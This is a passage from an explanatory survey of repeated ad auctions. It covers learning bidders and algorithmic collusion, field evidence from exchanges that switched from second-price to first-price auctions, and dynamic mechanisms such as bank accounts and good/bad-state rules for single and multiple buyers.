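The paper then tests whether learning bidders reach this equilibrium. Three bidders took part in ten million auctions, drew new values every round and saw only their own results. They used three common bandit algorithms, including EXP3. In some runs all the bidders used the same algorithm, and in others they used different ones. In every simulation their bids came close to the equilibrium, and first-price revenue was lower than second-price revenue by about the predicted amount.

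The simulations used a stable market in which bidders knew an item's value before bidding. The results show that low first-price revenue alone does not prove algorithmic collusion. According to the paper, they do not show that such collusion is unlikely in real markets.

### Are low bids collusion?

Collusion usually means that bidders keep bids low because each expects the other to punish her for bidding more. Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulated bidders cannot do this because they have no record of what their rivals did. This kind of collusion would also make second-price auctions more vulnerable than first-price auctions, which does not match the results. Suppose two bidders take turns winning and return to competitive bids forever if one of them cheats. With very small bid steps, this works in a first-price auction only if the discount factor is above 0.62. In a second-price auction it works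 at almost any discount factor, because the bidder whose turn it is can make cheating unprofitable by bidding high, without paying more herself.

Rawat describes research on price competition that separates the two cases. Calvano and colleagues (2023) call it spurious collusion when prices stay high only because the algorithms explore too little to find a profitable change. Douglas and colleagues (2024) prove that deterministic bandit algorithms always end up colluding in repeated games, while algorithms that keep experimenting at random do not. The Q-learners in the long simulation keep experimenting and still bid low, so the amount of exploration cannot be the whole problem. The more important problem is that their estimates for other bids are out of date, which full information corrects.

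Poor learning is therefore the best explanation for the simulated Q-learners' low bids, but real advertisers may bid low for other reasons, which call for different remedies. Showing bidders the minimum winning bid helps if they misjudge their alternatives, but should make little difference if they maximise return on investment and have already found their best bid. Rawat finds that a first-price format raises revenue when bidders have tight budgets but lowers it when they use contextual bandits. He prefers to ask which auction designs prevent low revenue without settling its cause, but his results show that a seller who misjudges the cause could choose the wrong format.

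### Four switches on one exchange

Bidders' values are hard to observe in the field, but a change of auction format shows how bidders adjust. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) studies an exchange run by Xandr, formerly AppNexus, where publishers moved from second-price to first-price auctions on different dates. The data cover hundreds of millions of auctions a day but include only daily totals for each publisher and bidder, so the researchers can calculate the average price of an ad but cannot see individual bids.

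They compare the price change at publishers that switched with the change over the same days at publishers that did not. Their July 2026 version adds a second method, which gives more weight to the comparison publishers whose earlier prices moved most like those of the publishers that switched. The table shows the initial price rise as a share of the earlier price.

| Date of switch | Publishers that switched | Simple comparison | Weighted comparison | What happened later |
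|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | 43% | Price still higher after two months |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | 25% | Most or all of the rise gone after about ten weeks |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | 25% | Unsteady, but most or all of the rise gone after 15 weeks |
| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | No clear rise | Rise gone after about a month in the simple comparison |

Theory predicts the initial rise if bidders do not shade enough. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, bidders who kept bidding their full values after the switch from second-price to first-price auctions would raise the average price by 100% with two bidders, 50% with three and 25% with five. Once they shade as much as they should, the average price returns to its old level, by revenue equivalence.

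The switches of 2019 and April 2020 roughly follow this path, but the largest switch, in 2017, does not, at least within two months. The fourth involves only one publisher, too few to show whether bidders had learned from the earlier switches.

Revenue can fall even when the price per ad rises. At the publishers that switched in September 2019, the average price rose by 21% in the first month, but ads sold fell from about 3 million to 1.7 million a day and revenue fell by about 30%. Goke and colleagues cannot see how many ads went unsold, so they cannot test revenue equivalence directly. However, they find that the number of ads sold did not fall significantly in the other three cases, and that most advertisers spread their spending over many publishers. Fixed budgets for particular publishers are therefore unlikely to explain the general rise in price.

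eMarketer's *First-Price Auctions Are Driving Up Ad Prices* (2018) reports similar results from an advertising agency's test of early first-price auctions. Ads cost 54% more than in second-price auctions even when the agency used a tool to shade its bids, and slightly more than that without the tool.

### Which bidders adjusted?

Some advertisers on the exchange used Xandr's own bidding software. After the 2017 switch, the price they paid rose by 39%, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after six days. Other bidders paid 84% more at first and were still paying more two months later. Prices also rose less for Xandr's software than for other bidders in two of the other three switches. In the third, in April 2020, they rose more for Xandr's software, but it had cut the number of ads it bought by 80% and may have kept only the most valuable ones.

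Bidder size was a poor predictor of bidding skill. After the 2017 switch, prices rose most for small bidders, but they rose less for medium-sized bidders than for large ones.

Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023) had data on individual bids for *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*. They study a platform that switched to first-price auctions in early 2019, and compare a large American website on the platform with the same publisher's foreign websites that switched later. The American website's revenue rose at first, though the increase was statistically significant only in the second and third weeks, and revenue was back to normal by about the fifth week.

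They then followed 11 long-running ads from one month before the switch to three months after it, using 19 million bids by four large bidding firms. On average, bids for these ads fell by only about 5%, and the price advertisers paid rose by about 35%.

To find out whether the bids were too high, Alcobendas and Zeithammer estimated the lowest value that could justify each one. Suppose a bid of $1.00 wins 40% of the time and a bid of $0.90 would win 35% of the time. The higher bid is worth making only if

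0.40(v − 1.00) ≥ 0.35(v − 0.90),

which requires a value v of at least $1.70. If the same advertiser bid $1.20 for the same space under second-price rules, when honest bidding was optimal, she is now shading too little.

The values needed to justify the bids were about 30% above the bids from before the switch, and this gap did not shrink over the three months. At the end, bids on about three quarters of the ads were still not shaded enough. One ad, whose bids fell by around 30%, showed no sign of overbidding at any point, but the same firm overbid on others. Under a more cautious test, which takes the highest weekly average bid before the switch as the advertiser's value, five of the 11 ads still showed clear overbidding throughout.

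Rising values are an unlikely explanation, since bids showed no general upward trend after the switch. On average, advertisers roughly doubled the number of ads they bought in the first two months, so they did not appear to know that prices had risen.

Goke and colleagues found a difference between bidders, while Alcobendas and Zeithammer found that the same firm could shade its bids well for one ad and badly for another. The two findings are compatible. The second study left out a large bidding firm connected to the platform, the kind of bidder that adjusted fastest on Xandr's exchange.

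The website's revenue returned to normal while these advertisers were still overbidding. To explain this, Alcobendas and Zeithammer suggest that the firms may have shaded more for new ads, or that other bidders shaded more or moved their spending elsewhere. The 11 ads are not typical, because most ads run for less time. But the result shows that a fall in revenue to its old level is weak evidence that every bidder has learned to shade.

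Shading can also develop without a change of format. Pan, Kitts and colleagues (2020) cite Pownall and Wolk's (2013) study of repeated internet auctions, in which bidders shaded about 26% more after ten rounds.

On the exchanges in these two field studies, the decline was mainly the loss of a temporary gain from the switch. Neither study finds that prices settled well below their second-price level. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, some other exchanges reported large losses after switching, but changes in demand and in the mix of ads make the cause hard to identify.

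### Reserves and the length of a test

Sellers tried to raise revenue with reserves well before the switch. Goke and colleagues describe software that adjusted reserves automatically, which publishers adopted because the highest bid was often far above the second-highest. Advertisers complained that the reserves came suspiciously close to their bids. eMarketer reports that some platforms raised the reserve after the bids had arrived. The winner then pays nearly her full bid in what she believes is a second-price auction, so she has reason to shade her bid in the next one.

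The Yahoo! field experiment mentioned earlier shows that better reserves can raise revenue in practice, but the gain may shrink as bidders learn to shade their bids. Bidders who do not know that their bids affect the reserve have no reason to bid less to bring it down, and those who find out may need months to respond. In the earlier example with two bidders, shading by one bidder removed about 40% of the revenue that the learned reserve had added. An experiment can rule out such a loss only if it runs long enough for bidders to respond.

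In a first-price auction, a short test can even give the wrong sign for a reserve's effect on revenue. For example, if the seller adds a reserve of 1/4 and the two buyers with values between 0 and 1 keep bidding half their values, she loses every sale in which both values are below 1/2 and gains nothing on the others. AdExchanger advises publishers not to test reserves in first-price auctions by comparing groups of auctions.

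| Reserve | Buyers' response | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bid half their values | 0.333 |
| 1/4 | Bid as before | 0.292 |
| 1/4 | Adjust to the new equilibrium | 0.375 |

A short test would lead the seller to reject a reserve price that would have raised her revenue by an eighth. A short test of a switch from second-price to first-price auctions would instead overstate revenue, because bidders would not yet have learned to shade. Alcobendas and Zeithammer warn that the slow adjustment they observed makes all short tests of large rule changes hard to interpret.

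## A first-price mechanism for one buyer of unknown sophistication

Suppose a single buyer draws a new value, uniform on [0, 1], each round. If she is myopic, the seller can earn at most 1/4 a round from her. If she looks ahead and trusts the seller, the seller can earn almost 1/2 by selling items in advance.

Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues designed a single rule for both kinds of buyer. They argue that a seller often cannot tell how a buyer behaves, that the law may forbid treating buyers differently, and that a buyer may change her behaviour later.

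### Selling items before the buyer knows their value

The seller can also collect for one round at a time, instead of for all the rounds at once as in the earlier example. She offers tomorrow's item today for slightly less than 1/2. A buyer who looks only one round ahead will accept, and will sometimes pay almost 1/2 for an item that turns out to be worth 0.1 to the buyer.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved a general result of this kind in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. When people face many independent copies of the same decision, linking the copies makes the loss from their private information negligible. In their mechanism, the frequencies of each person's reports must match the known distribution of her preferences. Suppose a buyer's value is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. She may then report 0.2 in only half of the rounds, so she does best to use those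 reports when her value really is 0.2.

*Dynamic Mechanisms with Martingale Utilities* calls up-front participation fees impractical in advertising, because buyers expect to inspect an item before they pay for it.

### Bank accounts

A seller can also link rounds without ever leaving the buyer with an overall loss. Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal dynamic mechanisms with ex-post IR via bank accounts*, have the seller keep a balance for the buyer. Each round has three steps:

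1. The seller takes some money from the balance.
2. The seller runs an auction in which honest bidding is optimal. The more money she has taken, the better the terms for the buyer.
3. The buyer deposits part of her gain from the auction.

On average, the better terms are worth as much to the buyer as the money the seller took, so she doesn't care how large her balance is and has no reason to misreport her value to change it.

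Suppose there are two rounds, and in each the buyer's value lies between 1 and 100 and is at least v with probability 1/v. Every fixed price in that range then earns 1 on average, so two separate sales earn 2. With a bank account, the seller charges 1 for the first item. A buyer who values it at 3 gains 2 and deposits that amount. In return, the seller lowers the price of the second item from 100 to about 13.5. The chance to buy at that price is worth 2 to her on average, which equals her deposit. The second sale still earns 1 on average, so the deposits are extra revenue and bring the total to more than 3.5.

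Mirrokni and colleagues prove that some bank-account mechanism earns as much as any rule that never leaves the buyer with an overall loss. The best such mechanism can be complicated, but a random choice among three simple ones earns at least a third of the maximum. *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* (2016) found a different optimal mechanism, which takes the buyer's whole gain in every round except possibly the last.

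A buyer may dislike waiting that long for her reward. *Dynamic Mechanisms with Martingale Utilities* therefore requires that she always expect the same payoff from the next item as from the current one. Its auction sets two price floors. The buyer gets the item if she bids above the lower floor, and she pays the lesser of her bid and the higher floor. Over many rounds, the seller still earns almost the whole surplus.

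In *Dynamic Mechanism Design in the Field* (2017), Mirrokni and colleagues tested a bank-account auction on advertising data and found that it raised revenue by 17%. But in *Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2020), they acknowledge that such mechanisms are not widely used, which they attribute to complicated rules and the need for reliable forecasts of values in every future round. The 2020 mechanism needs no forecasts and guarantees at least a fifth of the best revenue possible with forecasts.

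All these designs still assume that the buyer plans ahead to the last round and believes the seller will keep the rule until then. Agrawal and colleagues require only that she look one round ahead.

### Good and bad states

Their mechanism puts the buyer in either a good state or a bad state. The seller chooses a discount ε, a threshold price p and a chance of return ρ. The target for the buyer's bids is (1 − ε)μ, where μ is her average value.

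- In the good state, the seller accepts every bid, even 0, and the buyer pays what she bid.
- If the average of the bids accepted since she last entered the good state falls below the target, she moves to the bad state.
- In the bad state, the seller refuses all bids below p and accepts higher ones with probability ρ. If the seller accepts, the buyer pays her bid, gets the item and returns to the good state with a clean record.

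The buyer starts in the good state and always knows which state she is in. For values uniform on [0, 1], let ε be 0.2, so that the target is 0.4. Let p be the Myerson price of 0.5 and ρ be 1/9. Here is one possible sequence of bids:

| Round | State | Bid | Result | Average of accepted bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0.6 | Buyer pays 0.6 and gets the item | 0.6 |
| 2 | Good | 0.2 | Buyer pays 0.2 and gets the item | 0.4 |
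| 3 | Good | 0.1 | Buyer pays 0.1, gets the item and moves to the bad state | 0.3 |
| 4 | Bad | 0.3 | Seller refuses, since the bid is below 0.5 | |
| 5 | Bad | 0.5 | Seller refuses, as happens eight times in nine | |
| 6 | Bad | 0.5 | Buyer pays 0.5, gets the item and returns to the good state | Starts afresh |

### Why a buyer who looks ahead keeps bidding

Suppose a buyer who looks one round ahead has just entered the good state and values the current item at v. The next round is the last one she considers, so she plans to bid 0 in it.

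- If she bids 0.4 now, she gains v − 0.4 and stays in the good state. She expects to get the next item free, and it is worth 0.5 to her on average. Her total is v + 0.1.
- If she bids 0 now, she gains v but moves to the bad state, where she gets the next item at most one time in nine. Her total is at most v + 0.5/9, or about v + 0.056.

She therefore bids 0.4, even if the item is worth less than that to her, because v appears in both totals. Like the one-round planner in the earlier example, she takes a free item only in the last round of the game. In general, she gets v + εμ if she stays in the good state and at most v + ρμ if she leaves it, so she stays if ρ is below ε.

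A buyer who looks further ahead could consider taking a free item now, waiting in the bad state until she gets back, and then carrying on as before. Agrawal and colleagues compare this plan with one in which she bids 0.4 every round until the moment when the first plan would have brought her back. From then on, the second plan is at least as good, because her average is on target. Before then, the two plans differ as follows:

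- Leaving saves her (1 − ε)μ, or 0.4, in the current round.
- In each later round, staying earns her εμ, or 0.1, while waiting earns her at most ρμ, or 0.056. She has to wait at least 1/ρ rounds on average, which is nine. Staying therefore gains her at least 9 × 0.044, or 0.4.

So she has no reason to leave if (ε − ρ)μ/ρ ≥ (1 − ε)μ, which simplifies to

ρ ≤ ε/(2 − ε).

When ε is 0.2, the limit is 1/9 and the gain exactly equals the saving. With a finite horizon, staying is better, because a buyer who is still in the good state at the end can bid 0 in the last round she considers.

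The proof overstates the payoff of a buyer in the bad state because it ignores the payment of at least 0.5 that she makes to get out. In the uniform example, the seller could raise the chance of return to 24% without tempting any forward-looking buyer to leave. To work this out, the seller would need to know the whole distribution of values, not only its mean.

### What the other buyers do

A myopic buyer bids 0 in the good state, gets the item free and moves to the bad state. There she bids 0.5 whenever her value is at least 0.5, which is half the time. The seller accepts one such bid in nine, so she waits 18 rounds on average, including the round in which she returns to the good state. The seller earns 0.5 every 19 rounds, or about 0.026 a round. The general guarantee is ρ/(1 + ρ) times the Myerson revenue, which is 0.025 here. If the seller accepted 24% of these bids, revenue would be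 about 0.054 a round.

A no-regret learner ends up bidding like the myopic buyer. Agrawal and colleagues measure her regret against rules that assign a bid to each combination of state and value. In hindsight, the best bid in the good state is 0, because ordinary regret ignores the effect of a bid on the next state. If she stays in the good state for several rounds by bidding 0.4 on average, she adds about 0.4 to her regret each time, so she can do this in only a vanishing share of rounds. In the bad state, she can't often miss the chance to buy at 0.5 when her value is higher. The seller's guarantee is again 0.025.

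A no-policy-regret learner compares her earnings with the 0.1 a round she would have earned by bidding 0.4 from the start. In the bad state she can earn at most 0.056 a round, so she can't spend more than a vanishing share of rounds there, and the seller earns at least 0.4. For learners, ρ only has to be below ε. By setting ρ just under 0.2, the seller could raise the guarantee for a no-regret learner to almost 0.042.

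According to Agrawal and colleagues, the earlier method of trying each bid for a while also works here if the buyer treats the two states separately. Suppose she doesn't. If she tries 0.3 first, she falls into the bad state. If she then bids 0.4 in every round, she never gets out, because the threshold is 0.5, and she wrongly concludes that a bid of 0.4 earns nothing.

The table compares the mechanism with a fixed price of 0.5, ignoring the last round.

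| Average per round | Seller's revenue | Buyer's payoff | Share of items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism, buyer looks at least one round ahead | 0.400 | 0.100 | 100% |
| Mechanism, myopic buyer | 0.026 | 0.039 | 11% |
| Fixed price, either buyer | 0.250 | 0.125 | 50% |

Both types of buyer would prefer the fixed price. The forward-looking buyer gets every item under the mechanism, but the seller's revenue rises by slightly more than welfare does. If the seller were still choosing between the two methods, a forward-looking buyer would gain by appearing myopic.

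### The price of robustness

The mechanism guarantees the seller 0.4 from a forward-looking buyer and 0.025 from a myopic one. If the buyer looks ahead with probability q, this beats the fixed price when

0.4q + 0.025(1 − q) > 0.25,

that is, when q is above 60%. The threshold depends on ε:

| ε | Chance of return | Guarantee, forward-looking buyer | Guarantee, myopic buyer | Needed share of forward-looking buyers |
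|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.0025 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.0125 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.40 | 0.025 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 80% |

The mechanism is "robust" only in the sense that it guarantees a fixed share of what each kind of buyer could bring in, and for a myopic buyer that share is small, a tenth of the Myerson revenue. It does better when values vary widely. In the earlier distribution, values lie between 1 and a million, every fixed price earns 1, and the average value is 14.8. With ε at 0.2, the seller earns about 11.9 from a forward-looking buyer and at least 0.1 from a myopic one, so the mechanism beats a fixed price on average if at least 8% of buyers look ahead.

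No rule that never pays the buyer and never charges a buyer who bids 0 can avoid the trade-off altogether. Agrawal and colleagues prove that under any such rule, for some distributions, a seller who earns a share α of the Myerson revenue from myopic buyers cannot earn more than a share 1 − α/2 of the average value from all forward-looking ones.

The proof uses a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a value of at least x is slightly less than 1/x². The Myerson revenue is 1 and the average value is almost 2. At any price of 1 or more, a myopic buyer's expected gain is almost as large as her expected payment, so if the seller collects α from her on average, she gains about α. A buyer who looks ahead to the end could imitate her, so he must gain at least as much. The seller can therefore collect at most about 2 − α from him, or about 1 − α/2 of the average value.

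For α = 0.1, the limit is 95% of the average value, while the mechanism guarantees 80%. Agrawal and colleagues call their trade-off near-optimal, meaning it is within a constant factor of the best possible.

In theory, the seller can get closer to the limit by combining a posted price with the mechanism. In the uniform example, she could post a price of 0.5 for the first tenth of the rounds and then run the mechanism with ε = 0.02. She would earn about 0.466 from a forward-looking buyer and 0.027 from a myopic one, both more than with ε = 0.2. But a small ε gives the buyer almost no reward for staying in the good state, so the combination works only if the buyer is nearly certain that the seller will keep the rule.

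### Paying more than an item is worth

In the uniform example, a buyer who bids 0.4 every round overpays in 40% of rounds. Her gains in the other rounds usually outweigh these losses. Her chance of a net loss is about 14% after ten rounds, but less than 0.1% after 100.

Agrawal and colleagues reply that the seller never forces the buyer to pay. She can bid 0 at any time, so in every round her expected payoff over the rounds she considers is at least zero. This may not satisfy advertisers. Mirrokni and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that most internet advertising contracts let buyers set a hard limit on what they pay for any one item. An advertiser who sets this limit at the item's value cannot bid 0.4 for an item worth 0.1.

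If the seller may not charge more than the item's value in any round, revenue from buyers with limited foresight can be far lower. Agrawal and colleagues prove that for the distribution in which every fixed price earns 1, no such rule earns more than ln(kμ) + 1 a round from a buyer who looks k rounds ahead. She will pay at most kμ above the lowest value at which she would still buy, because that is the most the next k rounds could be worth to her. The seller therefore can't collect much of the very high values that make up most of the average.

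| Rounds the buyer looks ahead | Limit if she never overpays in a round | State mechanism with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

These figures are for values of up to a million. The limit would match the mechanism's revenue only if the buyer looked about 3,500 rounds ahead. But the mechanism earns this much only by making her overpay in about 92% of rounds while she hopes for a rare item worth thousands. The limit also explains why Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues did not promise buyers a gain in every round when they extended the mechanism to many buyers.

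Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues offer a modified version for a buyer who plans to the end of the game. The seller gives her a small credit at the start, lowers the target slightly in early rounds and stops charging once total payments reach a fixed amount. The buyer can then bid her value each round. In the uniform example, she pays an average of 0.5 per round for about 80% of the rounds and gets the remaining items free. Her total payment is the same as if she had bid the minimum throughout, and she very probably never overpays in any round. Over a million rounds, the credit and the lower targets cost the seller about 2% of revenue.

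This version solves one problem by worsening another. A buyer who bids her value gains nothing for most of the game and depends on the seller to give her the free items at the end. Buyers who look only a few rounds ahead still overpay in some rounds, because they bid the minimum that keeps them in the good state.

### Trust, departures and unknown values

A buyer risks much less under the original version than with an advance payment if the seller breaks the rule. She pays only for items she receives, and each round she gives up at most 0.4 compared with bidding 0. An advance payment for 100 rounds would put almost 50 at risk.

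The buyer must still have some trust that the seller will keep selling to her. If a buyer who looks one round ahead sees more than about an 18% chance that the seller will stop after this round, whatever she bids, she does better to bid 0 now. With ε = 0.02, a 2% chance is enough. The seller can therefore treat ε as roughly the amount of doubt the buyer can have before bidding 0. The same calculation applies if the buyer expects to leave for her own reasons, such as the end of a campaign.

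The seller loses little if a buyer leaves early, because she collects payments along the way. An advertiser who can open new accounts could do more harm, because every buyer starts in the good state and the advertiser could take a free item with each account.

The seller must also know the buyer's average value. If she believes it is 0.5 but it is 0.35, the buyer must pay 0.4 a round to stay in the good state, for items worth 0.35 on average, and will leave. If it is 0.6, the seller still earns 0.4 a round but misses a third of the possible revenue, so guessing too low is the safer mistake. Agrawal and colleagues state that the seller needs to know only the mean. That is enough for the guarantee against forward-looking buyers, but the guarantees against myopic and no-regret buyers also require the Myerson price, which depends on the whole distribution. If the seller estimates the mean or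 the Myerson price from the buyer's past bids, the buyer has a new reason to bid low.

Deng, Lahaie and Mirrokni, in *Robust Pricing in Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design*, later built a bank-account mechanism that tolerates both errors in the seller's estimate of the distribution and strategic behaviour by the buyer.

A running average is also a poor guide if values change over time. *Prior-free Dynamic Mechanism Design With Limited Liability* (Braverman, Schneider and Weinberg, 2021) gives the example of a buyer whose items might be worth nothing to her in the first half of the game and a great deal in the second. If she cannot pay more than an item is worth, she would fail any test of her average payments early on. Bank accounts also fail in this case, because the seller might have to carry a debt that grows in proportion to the length of the game.

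They study a seller who knows only the total value V of all the items to the buyer, and who may never charge more than an item's value in a round. Their solution, called pay-to-play, gives the buyer a share of each item that depends on her total payments so far. If she has paid a fraction w of V, her share is

min(e^(ew − 1), 1).

The buyer starts with 37% of each item without having paid anything. Her share rises to 61% once she has paid 18% of V, and to 100% once she has paid 37%. She may pay whenever she likes, but paying early gives her larger shares for longer. The seller earns V/e, or about 37% of the total value, up to a constant, and no mechanism can guarantee a larger fraction under these conditions. For 100 items worth 50 in total, the seller earns about 18. The state mechanism earns 40 when values follow a known, fixed distribution and the buyer looks ahead.

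## Extending the mechanism to many buyers

The state mechanism works for a single buyer because nobody else can affect what she gets in the good state. She wins every item as long as her average bid stays on target, but if she has rivals, she is no longer guaranteed to win any.

If the seller required each buyer's average payment to stay above a target, a rival could outbid one buyer for a while, even at a loss, until her average fell below the target and the seller moved her to the bad state. The rival would then face less competition. He could also choose to do this only if he saw her bid high, so a high bid today might hurt her later.

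Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues designed a first-price mechanism for n buyers that withstands such attacks. In each round, every buyer draws a new value from the same known distribution. The seller does not know how many buyers are naive or which ones.

A seller could instead deal with one bidder at a time. Drutsa (2019), in *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, does this for bidders with fixed values. In each round, the seller sets all but one bidder a reserve too high for them ever to accept. If values are at most 1 and no bidder's discount factor exceeds 0.9, a reserve of 10 is enough. The remaining bidder knows what her bid will bring her in that round, though she is still uncertain about later ones. The seller gradually learns who has the highest value, and over T rounds loses revenue on the order of log log T compared with charging that value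 every round. This works only with impatient bidders, and it would waste most of the welfare if values changed every round, because the seller would usually have excluded the bidder with the highest value.

### Ruling out strategies instead of predicting them

Auction theorists usually predict revenue by finding an equilibrium. Agrawal and colleagues think an equilibrium is unlikely to exist here, since some buyers plan far ahead, some do not plan at all and some do not believe the seller's announcement. They therefore derive a revenue guarantee by proving only that certain things will not happen.

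The analysis assumes only that buyers, whether myopic or forward-looking, avoid dominated strategies. Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov (2009) argued for this approach in a different kind of auction in *Single-Value Combinatorial Auctions and Algorithmic Implementation in Undominated Strategies*. Buyers do not have to coordinate, as they do in a Nash equilibrium, or assume that their rivals are rational. The drawback is that a buyer may have several strategies left and later wish she had picked a different one. The seller's guarantee must hold for every combination of the buyers' remaining strategies.

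This weak assumption makes the proof harder. To show that a forward-looking buyer never lets the seller move her to the bad state, the proof must establish that the least she can expect from staying in the good state, whatever her rivals do, is at least as much as the most she can expect after leaving. Showing that staying is usually more profitable is not enough.

Agrawal and colleagues describe learners by their regret, as in the single-buyer case. No-policy-regret learners again spend only a vanishing share of rounds in the bad state. An ordinary no-regret learner may end up in the bad state, but she must then learn to bid at least the reserve when her value is high enough and no rival is bidding that much.

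### The rules

All buyers start in the good state. The seller divides the game into epochs and begins each one by counting the buyers in the good state, m. She then does the following:

1. She sets one reserve for good-state buyers and another for bad-state buyers, and keeps both until the epoch ends.
2. She holds a few first-price auctions for bad-state buyers only.
3. She holds 2mH/(1 − δ) first-price auctions for good-state buyers only, where H = 4 ln(1/ε)/δ².
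4. When a good-state buyer has won H items, the seller rests her, which means that she sits out the remaining auctions of the epoch.
5. The seller counts the unsold items in the good-state auctions. Once there are mH/(1 − δ) of them, any good-state buyer who is not resting and bids below the reserve moves to the bad state permanently.
6. At the end of the epoch, resting buyers return to the good state.

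The seller chooses ε, δ and ρ, the share of auctions that she reserves for bad-state buyers.

With m buyers, the good-state reserve is (1 − ε) times the average of the top 1/m of values. For three buyers with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top third averages 5/6, so with ε = 0.5 the reserve is 0.417. A buyer who buys at this price only when her value is in the top third gains an average of 0.417 per item she buys.

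The bad-state reserve is close to the price at which a buyer would buy as often as she would win a Myerson auction. The seller calculates this price assuming at least n/2 bidders, then sets the reserve slightly lower so that a learner whose value is high enough always has something to gain by bidding the reserve.

The separate auctions let the seller collect some revenue from naive buyers without letting them compete with the good-state buyers. She can adjust the reserves between epochs to respond to the mix of buyers she finds. Because the reserves stay fixed within an epoch, one buyer's demotion does not immediately change the price for the others.

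With many buyers, the seller counts unsold items instead of testing average bids. An unsold item is evidence that every active buyer bid low, whereas a buyer who has won little may only have had strong rivals. The seller sets a limit on unsold items that is high enough to give a buyer sufficient chances to win items she wants. Once the limit is reached, buyers must bid the reserve whatever the item is worth to them, so they cannot wait indefinitely for bargains.

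Resting prevents a rival from shutting out the others by buying every item. Because each buyer can win only H items, every buyer is guaranteed at least mH/(1 − δ) rounds in which no rival meets the reserve, and can win any of these rounds by bidding exactly the reserve. Agrawal and colleagues call the strategy that exploits this the "good strategy". The buyer bids the reserve when its value is in the top 1/m and bids 0 otherwise. If the unsold count reaches its limit before the buyer has won H items, the buyer bids the reserve every time.

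In the example with three buyers and ε = δ = 0.5, H is about 11, so a buyer rests after 12 wins. The limit is 67 unsold items. The proof allows for a 25% chance that a buyer following the good strategy reaches this limit before she can rest. The actual chance here is below 1%, because reaching the limit would require her value to be in the top third in fewer than 12 of 67 rounds.

The good strategy earns her at least 2.3 per epoch on average under the proof's bound. In the bad state she can expect at most about 0.2, because with the ρ used in the main theorem, the seller holds only one bad-state auction every 384 rounds. If she stayed and had to buy 12 worthless items, she could lose up to 5 in the current epoch, but she would recover this within three more epochs. Looking about 500 rounds ahead is therefore enough in this example. The general proof must cover every distribution, so it requires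 about 1,780 rounds per bidder, or 5,300 here.

### One epoch with three buyers

Suppose two of the three buyers follow the good strategy and the third is myopic, bidding just above the reserve whenever her value is higher than that. The epoch has 133 good-state auctions and usually no bad-state auctions.

The myopic buyer's value exceeds the reserve of 0.417 in 58% of rounds, so she wins her 12 items in about 21 rounds and then stops bidding. The other two win about five items in that time. With less competition, they reach 12 wins each by about round 60. By then, about 24 items have gone unsold, far below the limit. The remaining 73 rounds have no bidders. At the end, all three buyers return to the good state, so the mechanism does not punish the myopic buyer for failing to look ahead.

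How the myopic buyer fares depends on the distribution. Suppose instead that values lie between 1 and a million and are at least v with probability 1/v, as in earlier examples. The top third of values then averages 41, and the reserve is 20.6. The two forward-looking buyers bid the reserve whenever an item is worth at least 3 to them. They usually overpay, but the rare items worth thousands make up for it on average. Both rest by about round 50. After that, almost everything goes unsold, because the myopic buyer bids in only 5% of rounds. The count reaches 67 around round 96, and the myopic buyer very probably bids below the reserve in the next round. The seller then moves her to the bad state permanently.

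| | Values from 0 to 1 | Values from 1 to a million |
|---|---|---|
| Good-state reserve | 0.417 | 20.6 |
| Items the myopic buyer wins | 12 | About 5 |
| Her state at the end | Good | Bad |
| Seller's revenue per round | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| Myerson revenue with three buyers | 0.53 | 3.0 |

In the second case, later epochs have two good-state buyers and a reserve of 14.1, and revenue is about 3.8 a round. The mechanism therefore earns more than the best one-shot auction when values vary very widely, but only about a fifth as much when they are spread evenly.

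### The revenue guarantee

The benchmark is the sum of two parts. The part for s sophisticated buyers is the average of the top 1/s of values, which is never less than the expected highest value among them. The part for naive buyers is the Myerson revenue from an auction with only those buyers. In the even-values example, with two sophisticated buyers and one naive buyer, the parts are 0.75 and 0.25, so the benchmark is 1. The expected highest value among all three buyers is only 0.75, so no mechanism could reach the benchmark without charging buyers more in total than they value what they win.

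The main theorem sets δ = ε and ρ = ε(1 − ε)⁴/12. Per round, up to a vanishing term, the seller then earns at least

(1 − ε)/4 × (sophisticated benchmark) + ρ(1 − ε)/2 × (1 − 1/e) × (naive benchmark).

At ε = 0.5, this is 1/8 of the sophisticated benchmark and about 0.04% of the naive one. Agrawal and colleagues prove a version in their appendix that multiplies the first term by (1 − δ)(1 − ρ), which reduces 1/8 to about 1/16. The lower figure is safer because the main theorem is supposed to follow from that version.

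| ε | Sophisticated share, main theorem | Sophisticated share, appendix | Naive share | Required lookahead per bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.5% | 20.1% | 0.16% | 229,000 rounds |
| 1/6 | 20.8% | 17.2% | 0.18% | 44,900 rounds |
| 0.3 | 17.5% | 12.2% | 0.13% | 7,300 rounds |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.2% | 0.04% | 1,780 rounds |

The naive share cannot exceed about 0.18% for any ε. The appendix version lets the seller choose δ and ρ more freely, which can raise the share to about 0.3%, but only with extremely long epochs. The share is so low because the seller cannot hold many bad-state auctions without making the bad state attractive to sophisticated buyers.

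Setting ε to 1/6 instead of 1/2 improves both guarantees but requires buyers to plan 25 times as far ahead. With ten bidders and a thousand auctions a day, that is about 450 days instead of 18.

The auction in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* extracts almost all the welfare from mean-based learners who are willing to overbid, so the Myerson revenue is also a low benchmark for these buyers.

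### What a constant factor is worth

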